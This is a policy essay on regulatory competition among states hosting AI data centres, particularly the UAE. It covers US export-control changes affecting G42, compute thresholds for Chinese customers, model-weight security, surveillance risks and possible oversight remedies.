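In a race to the bottom, developers move, or threaten to move, to wherever the rules are lightest, and governments relax their rules or delay new ones. A government may do this even if it thinks the rules are good. Suppose two identical hosts each value a data centre at $300 million and require safety tests that cost a developer $20 million. The tests prevent an expected $100 million of harm worldwide, but only $5 million of that would fall on each host.

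If one host drops the requirement, its site becomes worth $20 million more to the developer than its rival's. The host can win the contract, keep that $20 million and lose only $5 million from the added risk. The rival then drops its requirement too, and the bidding again leaves neither host with any gain from the contract. Each host is $5 million worse off than when both required the tests, and the developer's $20 million saving comes with $100 million of harm worldwide.

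Host states' race to loosen AI rules depends on looser rules saving developers money. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply wherever a company trains its model, so a host that exempts developers from similar duties saves them very little. The United States could also stop the race by refusing chips to any site without safety tests.

Researchers were proposing to regulate AI through its hardware before the Gulf's largest deals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argued that chips are a good point of control because few companies make them and governments can detect them, count them and deny them to particular buyers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies verify their customers and keep records of large-scale use. Such schemes are open to regulatory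 flight. If only one country imposes the duties, a customer who dislikes them can rent chips in another, and a country with five gigawatts of data centres would have the capacity to serve that customer.

*AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage & Regulatory Capture*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, predicts mostly fragmented national rules and warns against a race to the bottom (cited in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Fragmentation is a nuisance for developers, but it also makes regulation harder to escape by moving, because a company that avoids one country's rules may face another country's as soon as it sells there.

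Abiri is more worried about rivalry between governments, and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri rejects the three assumptions behind this belief: that a lead gained through speed will last, that rules greatly slow companies down, and that being ahead makes a country safer. On the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Gaps like this can shrink partly because the leading models are approaching a test's maximum score, but a lead of a few months still doesn't justify giving up a safety rule permanently.

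### Threats to leave, and actual moves

In May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply. He withdrew the threat within days. The EU adopted the Act the following year, and OpenAI still sells there. Leaving would have lost OpenAI its European customers. Moving its training to Abu Dhabi would not have freed it from the Act while it kept selling in Europe.

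A company's threat to relocate can influence a law even if the company never moves, and lawmakers rarely announce that they left out a clause because a company objected. Actual moves are better evidence, but the clearest ones were responses to rules other than those governing frontier AI. Facebook rewrote its terms to avoid a European privacy law, and Chinese developers rented compute in Johor to get around American chip controls. American developers have gone to the Gulf mainly for power, money and customers.

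Environmental law has a longer record. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can move a training run more easily than a manufacturer can move a steelworks. But the developer still needs hundreds of megawatts of spare power at the new site, which rules out most places with light rules.

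Some governments have responded to data centres by tightening their rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute America's speed to "jurisdictional arbitrage" between its own states, since developers can choose friendly ones far from large cities. Legislators in several of those states, including Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, have since proposed bills to block new construction. Singapore and Johor also became stricter as their data centre industries grew. In all these places, local people lived with noise, water use or higher electricity bills. They have much less reason to object to a dangerous model, because most of its victims would live elsewhere. Competition between hosts is therefore more likely to weaken rules on AI models than rules on water use.

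The United States, home to the developers, has already retreated further from regulating AI than any host state. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on US states' AI laws, though it was never enacted. According to Abiri, the moratorium's supporters said that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. They were worried about China rather than about developers leaving for Abu Dhabi.

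### Chinese customers in Gulf data centres

Competition for data centres has had a clearer effect on who can use American chips. Before July 2026, according to Just Security, American export licences limited Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in the UAE. BIS then exempted the Emirati government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies from licensing, so their new shipments no longer carry licence conditions.

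BIS restored much of the limit in November through the remote-access rule that also affected Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers changes of use, so an operator cannot avoid it by installing chips for Emirati customers and later reassigning them to Chinese customers.

The November rule appears to cover G42 despite the company's exemption. BIS placed the rule in part 744 of the export regulations, and under the July notice in the Federal Register, approved companies remain subject to that part.

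| Period | What G42 needed to import advanced chips | Limits on Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 July 2026 | A licence | Conditions in the licence |
| 10 July to 18 November 2026 | No licence | Older bans on dangerous uses and users; G42's private agreements |
| Since 19 November 2026 | No licence, unless the data centre provides significant compute to Chinese companies | The new threshold, as well as the older bans |

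BIS set the threshold for significant compute at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000 and a Blackwell chip between 36,000 and 40,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, or four to five racks of Blackwells. That many chips, running at 40% of their top speed for three months, would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, or 2% of a frontier training run. A Chinese developer could rent slightly less than the threshold from each of several operators. But data centres that share work over a network count as one, so the developer would have to use unconnected sites, which are badly suited to training a single model.

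Hiding the customer would be easier, because the rule depends on what the exporter knows and a Chinese developer can rent through a company registered in a third country. American law treats "an awareness of a high probability" as knowledge, according to Morgan Lewis, so an operator cannot escape the rule simply by not asking. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. Even so, American officials know less than they did when G42 had to report to them as a condition of its licences, unless G42's voluntary monitoring makes up the difference.

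The November rule came only four months after the exemption, which shows how quickly Washington can change its policy. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and some cloud companies are likely to ask for a higher threshold.

### Protecting model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

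The best-known published standard comes from the research organisation RAND. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes five levels of security. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, while one at level 5 can withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The researchers thought that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. They also list 38 kinds of attack, including bribing employees and gaining physical access to the machines.

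A developer can encrypt its files and limit outgoing traffic equally well in Texas and Abu Dhabi. Risks from people and physical access depend more on location. The Emirati state controls the police, the power supply and the residence permits of a largely foreign workforce, so it could put pressure on employees or enter a building. War adds another risk, since staff may have to leave a burning data centre while firefighters go in. A developer will also find it harder to arrange for American agencies to help protect its weights on foreign soil.

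American export rules no longer set a general standard for model weights held abroad. The July exemption contains no security requirements for the companies it covers. The November rule deleted the control-list category for model weights, which BIS had already stopped enforcing. Developers' main duties now come from other laws, such as the AI Act, which requires them to protect the most capable models from theft.

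Supporters of the Gulf projects reply that American companies bring American security with them. Some evidence supports this. Microsoft and G42 agreed to meet or exceed American standards, and G42 built a restricted computing area to satisfy Washington. Morgan Lewis expects measures like these to shape what American officials ask of other companies in the region. If so, the UAE's deals may have raised security standards in the Gulf. But the companies adopted those measures while they still needed licences, and most of the companies on the July list have no deadline that would regularly prompt BIS to check them.

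A developer can reduce the risk by keeping its newest weights at home and sending only older or smaller models abroad. That would also make the host's data centres less useful for the frontier work that Abu Dhabi hopes to attract.

### Surveillance and war

The July rule lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, import as many advanced AI chips as they can buy. They may also use the STA exception for goods that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, which include some police equipment. BIS separately removed restrictions on goods for Emirati missiles and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, and on Americans who help build them.

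Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove two traditional checks on authoritarian governments. Automated surveillance makes dissent easier to suppress, and automated work makes rulers less dependent on skilled people who might demand political rights. Surveillance is the more serious danger in the UAE, because foreigners who cannot vote already do much of the skilled work there. The ToTok case suggests that the state was interested in reading private messages on a large scale well before the current chip deals.

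Limiting the number of chips would do little to prevent surveillance. A police force can search camera footage and phone messages with a small fraction of the compute a frontier developer needs, and Huawei could supply a system of that size. A ban on certain uses, such as Microsoft's ban on using its chips held by G42 for surveillance, addresses the problem more directly. But Microsoft's ban covers only its own chips, and the exemption for government agencies includes no similar condition.

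The military changes are easier to justify. Iran has repeatedly attacked the UAE with missiles and drones, and an ally in that position has good reason to want better drones and air defences. But BIS published no conditions on how Emirati forces may combine AI with the weapons it made easier to build.

### What a host could contribute to oversight

A government that hosts data centres controls the part of frontier AI that inspectors can visit. It could count the chips in a building, check the operator's account of its work against the electricity bill, and require reports of large training runs and serious incidents. It could also admit foreign inspectors, which would give the world a source of information independent of the developer and its home government.

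Even the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus will be large enough for such reports to matter. If it holds 70,000 Blackwell chips running at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ calculations in a little over two weeks. California's law begins to treat a developer as a frontier developer at that point. The host would need the operator's records to be sure whether the chips had been used for training, because electricity readings are not a reliable way to distinguish training from answering users' questions.

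Most compute is in the United States, so American rules will affect more of the industry than any Gulf rule could. But a country's share of compute matters less for oversight than the size of its largest sites. A treaty requiring countries to report large training runs would have a serious gap if even one campus capable of them stayed outside it.

A host could also weaken oversight by refusing visas to inspectors, classifying a site as military or keeping an accident secret. The Carnegie researchers point to Chernobyl and the destruction of the Aral Sea, where officials suppressed bad news and dissent. They quote the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks authoritarian regimes are "more likely to make unsafe decisions regarding powerful AI systems". The Soviet comparison fits a state that develops its own models better than one that rents buildings to OpenAI, whose staff would report problems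 to managers in San Francisco. But an engineer in Abu Dhabi who wanted to warn the public would still have to consider Emirati laws on online speech. California's incident rules also would not cover an Emirati company that trained a model only for local use.

The published US–UAE terms deal mainly with where chips are and who uses them. The May 2025 framework included customer checks and measures to prevent chips from being diverted. The July 2026 rule does not require the UAE to test models, report training runs or disclose AI accidents.

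International promises about AI safety are broader but voluntary. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023. They recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, but took on no duty to admit inspectors. At the Seoul summit in 2024, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute joined other developers in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below set thresholds. Those promises cover the companies' own models and do not make G42 responsible for what its tenants train.

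### Would refusal send the Gulf to China?

Anyone who proposes stricter conditions must answer the objection that Gulf states would buy chips from China instead, with less scrutiny. Soliman argues that American influence in the region could erode significantly if Washington holds back while its rivals do not, and warns that China could eventually flood the world with cheap chips that are "good enough".

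China cannot do so yet. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it will make only 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026. America's largest technology companies are spending about $540 billion on computing hardware for AI clusters this year. If American chip output is worth roughly that much, 2% of it would be worth about $11 billion, enough to equip about 0.36 gigawatts. At that rate, China would need about fourteen years to equip Abu Dhabi's five-gigawatt campus, even if it kept no chips for itself.

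Washington can therefore attach conditions to a frontier-scale campus without much risk of losing it to Huawei. It has less influence over small systems for ministries and police forces, which China can already supply. In December 2025, Soliman judged that Huawei's best chip was only one generation behind the leading American ones. If China catches up, conditions that hosts would accept now will be harder to impose.

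### Which remedies would help?

Common minimum standards would solve the problem in the invented example, since neither host could win a contract by dropping the tests. The Carnegie researchers propose common rules on transparency, outside testing and incident reporting, and suggest the G7 or the OECD as forums for preventing races to the bottom on matters such as tax. No Gulf monarchy belongs to either. Standards agreed there would still apply to most tenants of Gulf data centres, because those tenants are American, but would not apply to an Emirati developer.

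The researchers want these standards to be part of a wider, loose coalition of democracies that would favour its members when allocating chips and share safety research. They would still work with the Gulf but not rely on it, partly because its states generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States. They also argue that a clear lead for democracies would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. Abiri's evidence that leads disappear within months weakens that argument, though a lead in chips may last longer than a lead in models.

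In their coalition plan, the researchers advise democracies to avoid "extraterritorial regulation with sweeping compliance burdens". Following this advice could make regulatory flight easier, because laws with extraterritorial reach, such as the EU's AI Act, are a large part of the reason a developer gains so little by moving to a lenient host. If democracies gave up such laws to help one another build faster, the Gulf's light rules would become more valuable.

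Soliman proposes building data centres in America, allied countries and the Gulf at the same time, and then connecting them. The Middle East Institute published this plan with support from the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm. Soliman wants Washington to designate the six Gulf monarchies as trusted AI allies and spare them "stringent approval processes". They would accept conditions on end users, on-site staff and the location of equipment in return for faster screening of their investments in America. Soliman also advises them to align their digital laws. This would reduce competition between them, but could produce a weak common standard as easily as a strict one.

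Both plans would allow some building in the Gulf. The Carnegie plan would do more for safety because it includes testing and incident reports, but it leaves out the hosts whose competition causes the concern. Soliman's plan includes those hosts, but its safeguards mainly control who gets the technology and would not show whether a model trained there was dangerous.

Duties on cloud providers would work under either plan. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so a law that made them verify customers and report large training runs would cover most of it, wherever the machines are. It would not cover G42 or Humain. The November rule already pushes operators toward verifying customers, because they now need to know where their large customers are headquartered.

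Conditions on chip sales could cover G42 and Humain too, and the United States could renew them with each generation of chips. Such conditions can be quite detailed. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires companies in China that buy certain less powerful chips to run "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. G42's exemption for much better chips has no such requirement. If every host had to accept the same conditions, none could attract developers by offering to waive them.

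The weakness of this remedy is that it depends on the American government, which removed the UAE's licence conditions in July and restored some of them in November. The government has so far used such conditions to keep chips from China, but it could also use them to require reports of large training runs and serious incidents. G42's exemption ends in April 2027, which gives BIS an opportunity to ask for both kinds of report, but the only change it has publicly requested is that G42 become an American company.
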